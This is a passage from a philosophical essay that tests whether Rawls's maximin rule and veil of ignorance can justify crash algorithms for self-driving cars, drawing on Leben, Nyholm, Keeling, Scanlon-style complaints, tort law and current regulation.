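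Rawls thought the original position comes close to meeting these conditions. The veil leaves the parties no basis for estimating the likely nature of their society or their place in it. They also cannot list the possible circumstances or foresee what each option would bring, as a table of gains and losses requires, so he claimed only that his principles bear "a relation" to the maximin rule. Their choice must also seem reasonable to their descendants. The minimum under his two principles includes basic liberties for everyone, which the parties do not want to risk for more wealth. The principle of utility might under some conditions justify serious violations of liberty.

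Rawls remarked that his two principles are those a person would choose for a society in which his enemy will assign him his place. But the parties do not believe they have such an enemy, because they should not reason from false premises. The three conditions therefore have to explain why they should choose as if they had one.

A crash may not supply that explanation. In the five-person case, each of the four pedestrians has a 0.05 chance of survival if the car slows down, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance if it swerves. Under either option, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Maximin has the car slow down because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05 rather than 0.01.

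### Likelihoods in the five-person case

The algorithm in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* cannot start without likelihoods, because each person's estimated chance of survival is its input. All that a party behind the veil still lacks is the knowledge of which person he is. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any of the five, his chances of survival are

slowing: (0.99 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 1.19 / 5 = 0.238

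swerving: (0.01 + 4 × 0.99) / 5 = 3.97 / 5 = 0.794

By following maximin, he gives up about 56 percentage points of his own chance of survival to raise the lowest chance in the group by four points.

Rawls's objection that such odds rest on no evidence is weak here, because the party knows that the crash involves one passenger and four pedestrians. The party could still ask whether to treat the five people or the two roles as equally likely, and the answer matters a good deal.

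| Party's chance of being the passenger | Chance of survival if the car slows | Chance of survival if the car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (each person equally likely) | 0.238 | 0.794 |
| 1 in 2 (each role equally likely) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | Between 0.05 and 0.99 | Between 0.01 and 0.99 |

Slowing gives him the better chance only if he thinks he is at least 49 per cent likely to be the passenger. With four pedestrians in the road, it is hard to see why he would think so.

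Even a party with no idea of his chances need not adopt maximin. His ignorance is a reason not to calculate an expected value, but several other rules also work without likelihoods. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing maximin*, concluded that Rawls's arguments do not show that maximin is the only rational way to choose in the original position. Under minimax regret, for example, the chooser works out how far each option falls short of the best he could have done in each circumstance, then takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the five-person case, the largest shortfall is 0.94 for slowing (if he is a pedestrian) and 0.98 for swerving (if he is the passenger), so this rule also favours slowing, but narrowly.

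Minimax regret and maximin do not always agree, as an example of Rawls's own shows.

### A sequence of tables

Rawls's example of a choice between 0 or n and 1/n or 1 is a series, with one table for each whole number n.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | n |
| Second option | 1/n | 1 |

Rawls conceded that, even if it is reasonable to follow maximin and take the second option while n is fairly small, it must become irrational at some point in the series not to take the first. When n is 100, taking the first option can leave someone at most a hundredth of a unit worse off than the other option would have left them, while taking the second can leave them 99 units worse off. Minimax regret therefore favours the first option.

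Rawls answered, as with the billion and the penny, that a just economy does not present such choices. He accepted that this makes the argument depend on facts, because he thought that principles have to suit the world people live in and that finding principles for every possible world would "outrun human comprehension". Anyone who applies maximin to crashes therefore has to check the facts about roads.

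A crash could produce Rawls's series if every figure in his table is divided by n. The original figures cannot all be chances of survival, because n grows without limit and a chance cannot exceed 1. Dividing by n makes no difference to how the options compare. The first option then yields 0 or 1, and the second yields 1/n² or 1/n, all of which could be chances of survival. Suppose that n is 10 and a car must go left or right. If it goes left, it will certainly kill a cyclist and leave its passenger unhurt. If it goes right, it will crush the cyclist against a wall, leaving her a 1 per cent chance of survival and the passenger a 10 per cent chance.

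Maximin sends the car right, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.01 there and 0 on the left. Both people will then probably die, although one of them would certainly have lived if the car had gone left. With n at 100, the chances on the right fall to 0.0001 for the cyclist and 0.01 for the passenger, and maximin still favours going right. Cases this stark must be very rare, but nothing about traffic rules them out, whereas Rawls thought that competition for good jobs rules them out in a just economy. In the milder five-person case, maximin lowers four people's chances from 0.99 to 0.05 to raise the lowest chance from 0.01 to 0.05.

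### The satisfactory minimum

In the five-person case, maximin guarantees only a 5 per cent chance of survival, which is clearly unsatisfactory. A chooser who meets Rawls's conditions cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, but for a pedestrian in this crash, the difference between a 5 and a 99 per cent chance of survival is nearly everything he has at stake.

This follows from how Leben defines a moral dilemma, not just from the figures in the example. He uses "danger cone" for the zone around another object's predicted path where a collision becomes likely. On his definition, a driverless car faces a moral dilemma when every possible action takes it into the danger cone of something else, so it has no safe option. If the car does have a path that avoids every collision, that path provides a satisfactory minimum, but any sensible rule would select it, so maximin isn't needed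 to make the choice.

The condition can hold in a dilemma if the worst result of one option is mild. Suppose one manoeuvre bruises all five people, while another leaves four of them untouched and breaks the fifth person's back. A party would surely accept the bruises, because avoiding them matters little compared with the risk of a broken back. Maximin gives a good answer here, but so does the equal-chance rule, since few people would take a one in five risk of a broken back to avoid a bruise. The two rules would lead to different manoeuvres only if very many people had to be bruised.

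Rawls's critics have doubted whether the condition holds even in the original position. The parties do not know how rich their society is, so it is not obvious how they could know that the worst position under his principles will be decent. Rawls has them assume that conditions allow their society to establish the equal liberties, or at least to move towards doing so. The minimum is therefore satisfactory largely because it includes these liberties, and he thought this argument becomes "practically decisive" once the priority of liberty is in place.

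Rawls's condition that the parties care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum supports the basic liberties more than it supports the difference principle. A rival society could have the same liberties and opportunities, guarantee everyone an adequate income, and otherwise aim for the highest average well-being. A party who cares little about gains above the minimum has no strong reason to reject that society. It is also unclear why he should insist on raising the lowest income as far as possible once it is adequate.

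In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls wrote that he should have presented his argument as two comparisons. The parties would first compare his two principles with average utility as the only principle of justice. They would then compare them with a mixed view that keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. He still favoured the difference principle in the second comparison, but admitted that the case for it is "less evident" and will probably never be as strong as the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity. Kaufman (2013) later re-examined the maximin argument and its critics in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*.

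In a crash there is no set of equal liberties that everyone keeps whatever the car does. Only the rule about the worst off would carry over, and Rawls considered that the less secure part of his argument.

### An outcome that nobody could accept

Grave risks give the chooser a reason to use maximin when it lets him avoid them. If he must choose between an option that could make him a serf and one that could not, he has a strong reason to take the one that could not, even if he would probably do well under either.

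In the five-person case, both actions carry grave risks. Slowing leaves four people each with a 95 per cent chance of dying, and swerving leaves one person with a 99 per cent chance. If 99 per cent is unacceptable, 95 per cent hardly seems acceptable, so the grave-risks condition gives no reason to prefer either action. A party who dreaded being in the car's path might also consider his chance of being there, which is four in five if the car slows and one in five if it swerves. His dread is therefore a reason to swerve.

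### Hiding how many people are in each position

Leben's thicker veil also hides how many people are in each position. This can restore one of the conditions, because the parties then cannot work out the figures 0.238 and 0.794. Leben notes that someone who knows that one member of a fifty-person society is paralysed could calculate a 2 per cent chance of being that person. He wants the party to think instead, "I have no idea what my chances are." He believes this ignorance makes everyone's interests identical, so that they cooperate fully.

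But if each of the fifty people thinks he has a 2 per cent chance of being paralysed, they already have identical interests and would reach the same answer. Hiding the probability from them changes which arrangement they agree on, probably in favour of the paralysed person. That arrangement may well be better, but the need for agreement does not show that it is.

Kaufman describes Rawls's parties as people who lack information that is "irrelevant from the standpoint of justice". Wealth and race fit that description in a society. Leben and the utilitarians disagree about whether the number of people who will die in a crash is also irrelevant, so hiding that number behind the veil settles the dispute in Leben's favour before the parties begin to reason.

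*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* mentions another reply from Leben, that every moral rule produces some counterintuitive results if followed consistently. That is true, but the same point applies equally to the equal-chance rule, which would have the car swerve here.

A thicker veil also doesn't change whether the crash meets Rawls's other conditions. The guaranteed minimum is still a 5 per cent chance of survival, and somebody still faces near-certain death under either option. Rawls thought the conditions support maximin most strongly when they hold together, so a party who meets only the condition of not knowing the likelihoods has a much weaker reason to use maximin than the parties in the original position.

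### How far a car can trust its estimates

A defender of maximin could also argue that the survival estimates are too unreliable to count as knowledge. If so, a crash would meet Rawls's condition about likelihoods even if the parties knew how many people were involved.

Leben describes how a car might arrive at such estimates. Its sensors build a map of its surroundings, and software sorts the objects into vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and so on. The car then predicts where each of them will go and estimates how certain each prediction is. Predictions further ahead are less certain, so the range of possible positions widens over time, like the forecast track of a hurricane. The range is wider for fast vehicles than for pedestrians. A separate calculation gives the risk of harm to each person in a possible collision.

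An autonomous wheelchair that Benjamin Kuipers and Jong Jin Park built at the University of Michigan plans in a similar way. It generates about 400 possible paths, checks which are likely to end in a collision, and updates its choice up to five times a second. A car that planned this way could have ranked the same two collisions differently a fifth of a second earlier.

If the car cannot tell someone's age or size, or how many people are in another vehicle, Leben would have it use an average. This can defeat the purpose of maximin. Suppose that a car must hit one of two pedestrians. It estimates that the first has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the impact. The second is a frail man of 85 whose real chance is 10 per cent, but the car assumes he is of average age and estimates 30 per cent. If it follows maximin, it will hit the old man, who was the worse off of the two.

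Recent work suggests that such gaps are normal. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars and moral dilemmas, and complains that its argument lacks an engineer's point of view. He writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always determine how many people are involved. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. He also thinks probabilities are difficult to estimate in real time. A car that drives well in one environment may not do so in others, and reports of progress often omit the environment.

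Hölzer's review article does not measure how often the systems make errors. His source for the point about counting people is a 2021 survey of research on partly hidden pedestrians, and newer systems may do better. Still, he gives good reasons to doubt that a car could tell a 5 per cent chance of survival from a 1 per cent chance.

Bad estimates can count for or against maximin. If a car cannot tell whether an oncoming minibus is carrying one person or twelve, the equal-chance rule has a serious problem because it depends on the number. Maximin is less affected because it needs the number only to break ties. But an error of a few percentage points in the lowest chances is enough to reverse maximin's choice, whereas the equal-chance rule would favour swerving until the pedestrians' chance of surviving the impact rose from 5 per cent to almost 75 per cent.

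The argument from bad estimates is therefore awkward for Leben. Rawls thought maximin suited people without reliable estimates of likelihoods because the rule ignores likelihoods. Leben's version compares them, and when two people have similar chances, its result depends on ranking those chances correctly.

### Uncertainty about identity and uncertainty about outcomes

A party to Leben's agreement does not know which of the people at the scene he is, and he may not know what will happen to them if the car swerves. The veil creates the uncertainty about identity, which would remain even if the car had perfect sensors. The uncertainty about outcomes comes from limits in what the car has detected and predicted, and it would exist without the veil.

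Leben does not let a party use the odds of being each person in the crash, but he relies on estimates of what will happen to them. By Rawls's condition about likelihoods, this is the wrong way round. A party who can count five people knows the exact odds of being each of them, while the figure of 0.05, which decides what the car does, may be little better than a guess.

A designer can be cautious about outcomes without imagining that she might be anyone at the scene. She can ask which action would still be acceptable if the estimates were wrong, an approach engineers call robust choice. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, which gives a pedestrian ahead a 10 per cent chance of dying, or swerve around her into what looks like an empty cardboard box. There is a small chance that someone is inside the box, and the impact would have a 90 per cent chance of killing them. Swerving causes fewer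 expected deaths if the chance that the box is occupied is below about 11 per cent.

The software puts that chance at 5 per cent, which favours swerving, with 0.045 expected deaths against 0.1 for braking. But perhaps the software often misjudges boxes, and the true chance could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, swerving causes 0.27 expected deaths. A designer who wants to avoid the worst of these results will have the car brake. This reasoning is much closer to the maximin rule of decision theory than Leben's comparison of different people is. It also comes closer to meeting Rawls's condition about likelihoods, since the 5 per cent estimate is not reliable.

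It also has that rule's weakness. Any plastic bag in the road might hide a kitten or a child, so a car that prepared for the worst conceivable case would constantly stop and be hit from behind. The designer therefore has to leave out remote possibilities, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

Hölzer argues that braking, rather than evasive action, should be the default in crashes. In the five-person case, a car with that default would hit the pedestrians, as Leben's car would. If the two lowest figures were swapped, so that each pedestrian had 0.01 and the passenger 0.05, it would still hit the pedestrians, but Leben's car would swerve.

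Doubt about the survival estimates would not be enough to justify the default in that case. Suppose a pedestrian's chance of surviving the impact is anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent, and the passenger's chance of surviving the wall is anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. Slowing would then leave at most 2.59 expected survivors, and swerving at least 3.96. As long as the car has counted the pedestrians and identified the wall correctly, swerving gives more expected survivors on every estimate in these ranges. Braking would need a different justification, for example that a car should not turn a danger towards a person it did not already threaten. Hölzer points out that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson once thought it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but later gave up that view.

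## Whether a programmed response is a single decision or a public rule

A driver who swerves to miss somebody makes the decision within a second or so, and it affects only the people on that stretch of road. The makers of a self-driving car choose its response months or years in advance, when nobody can know who will step in front of it, and they install the same response in every car they sell. Some philosophers therefore think it is a mistake to start by asking what one car should do in one crash.

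Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued for this view in 2016, after newspapers had begun comparing self-driving cars with runaway trolleys. The bystander in a trolley case makes one choice alone and knows its results. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) summarises their argument that many parties design crash software together, ahead of time, and have to consider many more factors than the bystander does.

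Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, points out that real crashes immediately raise questions of blame, which teachers usually tell students to set aside when discussing trolleys. When a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, the company accepted part of the responsibility and promised to update its cars' software to predict buses better. A human driver might also have learned from the collision, but Google's update would change how all its cars behaved near any bus.

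Johannes Himmelreich thinks that ordinary driving raises harder questions than crashes do, and that a whole city or society has to agree on the answers. One such question is how fast a car should approach a crossing. Suppose a city's cars approach crossings 50 million times a year, with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian each time. On average, five people would die each year. If the cars slowed down enough to halve the risk, adding four seconds to each approach, the city would save two or three lives a year and lose about 56,000 hours of travel time. The choice of speed is plainly a moral decision, even though no single approach to a crossing looks like one.

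Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that braking in an emergency does not avoid such questions, because cars also distribute risks among road users in regular traffic. A car that always brakes in an emergency still has to pass each cyclist at some distance.

### What trolley cases can still contribute

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, in response to the common objection that cars will never encounter such cases. No real gas is ideal, but physicists can still use the law to predict the behavior of many real gases. Philosophers can likewise use an imaginary crash to test whether one feature of an act matters, because they can hold everything else fixed.

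In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. If it brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill them. Someone who thinks that only the amount of harm matters must say that the car has to accelerate. Keeling thinks it may brake, and concludes that it matters whether a car kills people or lets them die.

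Nyholm and Smids objected that trolley cases leave out risk. Keeling replies that a designer has to know how bad each outcome is before she can weigh it by its likelihood, and that cases whose outcomes are certain help with this first step. That seems right, but such cases cannot show how to share risks among people, because they involve no risk.

Keeling also concedes that algorithms such as Leben's, which take a trolley case as input and return an action, assume more knowledge than a car will have and don't fit the way engineers build driving software. He would use trolley cases to find out what makes a response right, and then have engineers, philosophers and others use the answer when they design the car. On this view, as on Nyholm and Smids's, the moral deliberation takes place before the car is on the road.

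### Justifying a rule and justifying an act

Rawls had drawn a similar distinction in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), before *A Theory of Justice*. If someone asks why a particular man is in prison, a judge can point to the past and answer that he robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If someone asks why there are prisons at all, a legislator has to point to the future effects of having them, perhaps by saying that punishment protects people from crime.

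Rawls thought the two questions were also separate for promises. The practice of promising is useful because it stops people from reconsidering each promise on its merits, so a person can't excuse breaking a promise just by showing that it did slightly more good. In the same way, a batter in baseball can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best for everyone this once.

If a pedestrian's family asks why a car did not swerve, the company that made it can answer that the car followed a rule the company had installed and the regulator had approved. The family can then ask why the car had that rule, and the company has to defend the rule across all the cases it covers.

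The comparison with baseball is imperfect. Nobody could strike out without the rules of baseball, but a car can hit a pedestrian even if no rule covers crashes. Rawls contrasted practices like baseball with rules of thumb, which summarise what usually works and which people may set aside when they can see that it won't. A crash rule is in some ways more like a rule of thumb, but a car can depart from it only if its designers have made that possible.

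The distinction between rules and acts does not favour maximin either. Rawls used it to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it would permit punishing the innocent or breaking promises too easily. A utilitarian can choose the rule that does the most good overall and install it in every car.

Leben's algorithm is itself a rule, since every car would follow it. Leben and his critics can therefore agree that developers install rules and still disagree about whether to assess a rule one crash at a time or by its effects on everyone over many crashes. The two methods can give opposite results even when all the crashes are identical.

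### One hundred copies of the same crash

Suppose that half of a city's million people ride in self-driving cars and never walk on its roads, while the other half walk and never ride. Over some period, the five-person crash happens a hundred times, each time to different people, and nobody can tell beforehand who they will be. The crashes put 400 walkers and 100 riders in danger. If the cars slow down, each walker in a crash has a 95 per cent chance of dying and each rider a 1 per cent chance. If the cars swerve, each walker has a 1 per cent chance of dying and each rider a 99 per cent chance.

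| Installed rule | Expected deaths among walkers | Expected deaths among riders | Each walker's risk | Each rider's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 380 | 1 | 7.6 in 10,000 | 0.02 in 10,000 |
| Always swerve | 4 | 99 | 0.08 in 10,000 | 1.98 in 10,000 |

Maximin applied to the two groups selects swerving, because the worse-off group then faces a risk of about 2 in 10,000 instead of 7.6 in 10,000. But maximin applied at the scene still selects slowing in all hundred crashes.

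The results differ because the two methods treat numbers differently. At the scene, four pedestrians with a 0.05 chance count the same as one. A group's risk depends on how many of its members die, so maximin over groups adds up deaths within each group, but it does not let gains to one group make up for losses to the other.

### Which positions to compare

The result also depends on how many people ride. If only 200,000 do, slowing gives each of the 800,000 walkers a risk of 4.75 in 10,000, while swerving gives each rider a risk of 4.95 in 10,000, so maximin over groups selects slowing. It selects swerving once more than about 21 per cent of the population rides. The number of crashes doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling the crashes doubles every risk. A regulator who followed maximin would therefore have cars slow and hit the pedestrians while the technology was new, then swerve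 into the wall once it had become common.

Drawing the groups more narrowly can also reverse the result. Suppose that half the riders in the original hundred crashes are night-shift workers on their way home, and that the city has 10,000 such workers. Swerving would give each of them a risk of 49.5 in 10,000, compared with the walkers' 7.6 in 10,000 under slowing. If the groups include only the 400 pedestrians and 100 passengers in the crashes, the risk is 95 per cent for pedestrians under slowing and 99 per cent for passengers under swerving, so maximin selects slowing, as it does for Leben.

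Rawls wanted to compare only a few positions, mainly those of equal citizenship and of people's places in the distribution of income and wealth, so walkers and riders are not representative positions. The poor are a representative position, and they may walk more than other people. If 160,000 of the city's poorest 200,000 people are walkers, the average risk for that group is about 6.1 in 10,000 under slowing and 0.5 under swerving. The difference principle would then give some support to swerving, although the cars' effect on the group's lifetime incomes would also matter.

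In a real city, most people both walk and ride. If everyone does so equally, there is only one group, and everyone in it is safer if all cars swerve. Each person's risk is then 1.03 in 10,000, compared with 3.81 in 10,000 if all cars slow.

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asks whether all cars should have the same "ethics settings". Gogoll and Müller, whose argument Hübner and White discuss, think that owners who choose their own settings will end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers for this city support this view. The table gives one owner's risk of death, in chances per 10,000.

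| | Everyone else's car slows | Everyone else's car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Her car slows | 3.81 | 0.05 |
| Her car swerves | 4.79 | 1.03 |

She is safer if her own car slows, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone faces a risk of 3.81 instead of the 1.03 they could all have had.

This is awkward for Leben, who thinks that a moral theory should lead self-interested people to cooperate. A single crash offers no mutual gain, but choosing an installed rule does. The people of this city can get that gain only if their cars do the opposite of what his algorithm recommends. He could answer that the gain disappears if some people never ride, as in the divided city.

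### Complaints before and after a crash

Scanlon's test compares the objections that individuals could raise against a rule, but these objections change as people learn more. A prior complaint concerns the risk that a rule imposes on someone before anybody knows whom it will harm. In an after-the-fact complaint, the person who was harmed, or someone speaking on her behalf, objects to the harm itself.

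In the city where people either walk or ride, the strongest complaint is different at each point.

| When people compare complaints | Against slowing | Against swerving | Rule with the weaker complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows who will crash | Each walker has 7.52 in 10,000 more risk than under swerving | Each rider has 1.96 in 10,000 more risk than under slowing | Swerving |
| When a crash has become unavoidable | A pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival | The passenger has a 0.01 chance of survival | Slowing |
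| After all the crashes | Each person who died lost her life | Each person who died lost her life | Neither, until one counts the deaths |

In the last row, each death causes an equally strong complaint, and Scanlon allows numbers to break such ties. Slowing leads to 381 deaths and swerving to 103, so swerving wins there too. Leben's result therefore depends on comparing the options after the car has made its estimates and before anybody has died. That may be the natural moment for someone who thinks of the car as the one deciding, but it is less natural for a developer, who has to choose long before the crash.

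Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, uses an example to defend judging complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known. A million children will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The first will save them all but leave each with a limp. The second has a 99.9 per cent chance of protecting a child completely and a 0.1 per cent chance of doing nothing. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, although about a thousand would die. Each of those thousand would have a stronger complaint afterwards than a child with a limp, so a policy that gave priority to the strongest complaint after the fact would choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a limp.

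Judging by prior complaints can also justify too much. Hübner and White raise this objection to Gogoll and Müller, who argue that self-interested people who can't foresee their part in a future accident would choose to minimise harm. The same reasoning supports the philosopher John Harris's imaginary survival lottery. Whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer selects a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and use the organs to save the patients. Everyone's risk of an early death goes down, so nobody has a prior complaint, but most people find the lottery abhorrent.

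Hübner and White conclude that crash rules must distinguish people already involved in an impending crash from people who are not. Under this distinction, a car may choose among those already in danger but may not mount the pavement and hit someone who was not. It is unclear which group the passenger in the five-person crash belongs to, because he is in the car that creates the danger, but the wall threatens him only if the car turns towards it.

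Frances Kamm described a similar problem in 1996, as Nyholm recalls. Her self-driving ambulance must be programmed either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Suppose that rushing saves ten patients a year and kills two pedestrians, and that everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian. No one has grounds to complain beforehand, but many people will still think the ambulance must not run somebody over to get a patient to hospital. A good rule probably has to give people the lowest risk they can share while respecting limits on what a machine may do to any of them.

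### Whether wide use makes a rule part of the basic structure

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that Rawls's principles apply to some AI systems. He understands the basic structure of society as a set of sociotechnical systems, in which people, rules and technologies work together. A welfare office, for example, consists of its staff, its regulations and the software that decides who gets a payment. Because AI increasingly shapes how such systems operate, he concludes that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI used in them. These norms require that its use be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and lead to fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

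This argument depends on where people use a system, not just on how many use it. Hundreds of millions of people use spelling checkers, which hardly affect anyone's rights or income, but a program that only one tax authority uses can affect the prospects of everyone in the country.

A critic can accept that AI now belongs to the basic structure and still deny that each system has to satisfy the difference principle. Rawls pointed out that one institution may make up for a fault in another. A tax program that is slightly worse for the poor might be acceptable if it costs much less to run and the government spends the savings on their schools.

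Many proposals for fair algorithms try to satisfy the difference principle in each situation where an algorithm makes a decision. In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024), Ulrik Franke objects that the principle applies to society as a whole, and that satisfying it in every part does not guarantee satisfying it in the whole.

Suppose a program makes two decisions that affect Ann and Ben. In the first, it can give Ann 1 and Ben 9, or give each of them 2. In the second, it can give Ann 9 and Ben 1, or give each of them 2. Maximin selects the equal option both times, so each ends up with 4. If the program had selected the unequal option both times, each would have had 10. A defender of case-by-case maximin can reply that it leaves everyone worse off in this way only when different people lose in different decisions, and that nobody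 who dies in the first crash will benefit from the next. That is a fair point about deaths, but it doesn't apply to the risks people run beforehand.

### Credit, welfare and braking

The case for calling an installed rule part of the basic structure is stronger for some systems than for others.

| | Credit scoring | Welfare eligibility | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule distributes | Loans, and so access to homes and businesses | Income for people who have little else | Risks of injury and death |
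| Whether people can avoid it | Hardly, if most lenders use similar scores | No, if they need the money | No, if they use the streets |
| How its effects build up | Over decades, and from parents to children | Over months or years of low income | Through rare and separate events |
| Nearest part of Rawls's theory | Fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle | The social minimum and the difference principle | Security of the person, under the first principle |

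Suppose lenders' software approves 60 per cent of applicants from a city's richer districts and 40 per cent from its poorer ones. Of every 100,000 applicants from the poorer districts, 20,000 more will go without a loan than if they were approved at the richer districts' rate. Many of these families will never own a home to borrow against or leave to their children. This is the kind of lasting difference in prospects that Rawls had in mind, and it exists even if each refusal has a sensible explanation.

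It would still be foolish to program the software to favour the poorest applicant each time. Someone who can't repay a loan may end up poorer because she got it. The difference principle is better suited to questions about the credit system as a whole, such as whether lenders may use postcodes and whether the state should guarantee some loans.

Welfare software determines who gets the minimum income that Rawls thought a just society must secure. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which a royal commission condemned in 2023, shows how much harm one programmed rule can do. The government checked people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual earnings over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she would seem to owe back benefits she had properly received while out of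 work. The error most affected people with irregular work, who were already badly off.

Emergency braking can kill someone, so it is no less serious than credit or welfare decisions. But it seldom determines the social position a person starts from, such as their class. If it belongs to the basic structure at all, it does so because the state must protect people's bodies and lives, a duty Rawls places under his first principle.

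### Tort law

Tort law, the law of wrongs for which people can sue, covers claims such as an injured pedestrian's. The legal scholars David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana think Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should determine all private law, torts included. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, agrees with them about much of property and contract law and about wrongs committed in business, but not about injuries to persons in daily life. He places most of these injuries under Rawls's first principle, because they impair people's ability to use their basic rights and liberties, whatever their class.

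Freeman places traffic accidents under the first principle but thinks product liability is better suited to the difference principle. A self-driving car crash is both a traffic accident and a product liability case, since a pedestrian may sue the company because its product failed. Freeman's swimming pool example suggests how he might classify it. When a pool malfunctions and drains with children in it, he treats their injuries as wrongs to their freedom and integrity as persons, although a pool is also a product. By that reasoning, the standard of care for a car's software should depend on what people need in order to use the streets safely as equals, not on what most benefits the poorest class.

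Freeman gives the difference principle a larger role in damages. A manager among the best-paid 0.1 per cent of Americans earns about 3.3 million dollars a year, so if an accident paralyses him with twenty working years ahead, he loses about 66 million in earnings. A cleaner who earns 30,000 dollars a year would lose 600,000 over the same period. Freeman suggests limiting such awards, as the September 11 compensation fund did with its cap for high earners.

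This matters for machines, although Freeman does not discuss them. A company that programmed its cars to minimise the damages it expected to pay would have a reason to steer them away from the manager and towards the cleaner. Limits on damages would weaken that incentive, and a ban on using such information in crashes would remove it.

Both sides in this dispute agree that judges should not settle each case by asking who is worse off. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana say that courts should not derive negligence standards directly from the difference principle, which concerns the complete set of legal rules. Freeman agrees that the principle applies mainly to systems of rules, and adds that judges lack the economic knowledge to apply it well. Rawls made the same point about courts in *Justice as Fairness*. A car is much worse placed than a judge to apply the principle, because it has only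 a fraction of a second to act and no information about wages or taxes.

### Rules that citizens could accept

Himmelreich thinks that crash rules require a compromise among people who disagree about morality, and so pose a political problem more than a moral one. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a majority might favour an immoral rule. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) look for a position between the two, in which regulation rests on moral commitments, but only those that all reasonable citizens share. They think crash rules need this kind of justification because they set priorities between fundamental rights, such as bodily integrity and freedom of movement.

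Their method is a version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Researchers first find out which relevant commitments citizens share, for example that people have a right to mobility and that killing differs from letting die. They then look for conflicts among these commitments, revise them where necessary, and choose the most plausible system that results. Surveys of public opinion supply evidence at the start but don't decide the outcome. Nyholm reports that Harris, who imagined the survival lottery, also objected to basing such decisions on quick reactions to cartoon dilemmas and wanted slow legal and moral deliberation instead.

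Brändle and Schmidt decline to use the original position for this purpose. They think people can reason publicly without it, and that whether citizens of a given country share it is an open question. They note that anyone who did use it for cars would have to adapt it to the constitutional or legislative stage of Rawls's sequence.

If citizens agree on enough, the method might yield a definite rule. Brändle and Schmidt give the example of a rule that a car must keep its initial direction unless it can significantly reduce the risk to the worst-off party. In the five-person crash, a car following this rule would hit the pedestrians. It would probably still do so if the two lowest survival chances were reversed, since a gain of four points hardly seems significant.

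If citizens agree about very little, a country might hold self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. Brändle and Schmidt call this a stopgap and find it unsatisfying because it gives up the chance to adopt better rules that only a machine could follow. Traffic law also contains many terms that programmers would struggle to define, such as "anticipatory driving". Citizens might even decide not to allow the cars, for instance if they shared the belief that automated decisions about risk treat people as objects.

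Requiring agreement among all reasonable citizens protects people from having to live under a rule they find alien. It may also leave the hardest crash cases undecided, because reasonable citizens disagree about whether the number of people harmed should matter. Citizens would then vote among the rules that respect everyone's basic rights.

### Regulators, developers and vehicles

Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages, and a legislature or regulator that sets crash rules belongs at the legislative stage. Its members can't know who the next victims will be. But unlike Rawls's imagined legislators, they know whether they own a car that the rules cover, so they have to reason as if they did not.

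A developer also installs a rule without knowing whom its cars will meet, but this doesn't make it impartial, because it knows that passengers are its customers and pedestrians mostly are not. Surveys that Nyholm cites suggest that the pressure to favour passengers could be strong, since people want other people's cars to minimise harm but want their own to protect whoever is inside. A public body therefore has reason to limit the developer's choices. Within those limits, the developer's policy belongs to what Rawls called local justice.

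In Rawls's four-stage sequence, an autonomous vehicle belongs at the last stage, with the judges and administrators who apply rules to particular cases. Programming it to reason from the original position would give it the legislature's job of choosing rules, but with the last stage's knowledge of the particular case.

Lawmakers have settled only part of the question. Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since 2021, requires accident-avoidance systems that put human life first and do not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid ranking occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is close to Brändle and Schmidt's stopgap.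 In the United States, states largely decide which cars may operate and federal regulators can order recalls, but manufacturers have mostly chosen the crash response themselves.

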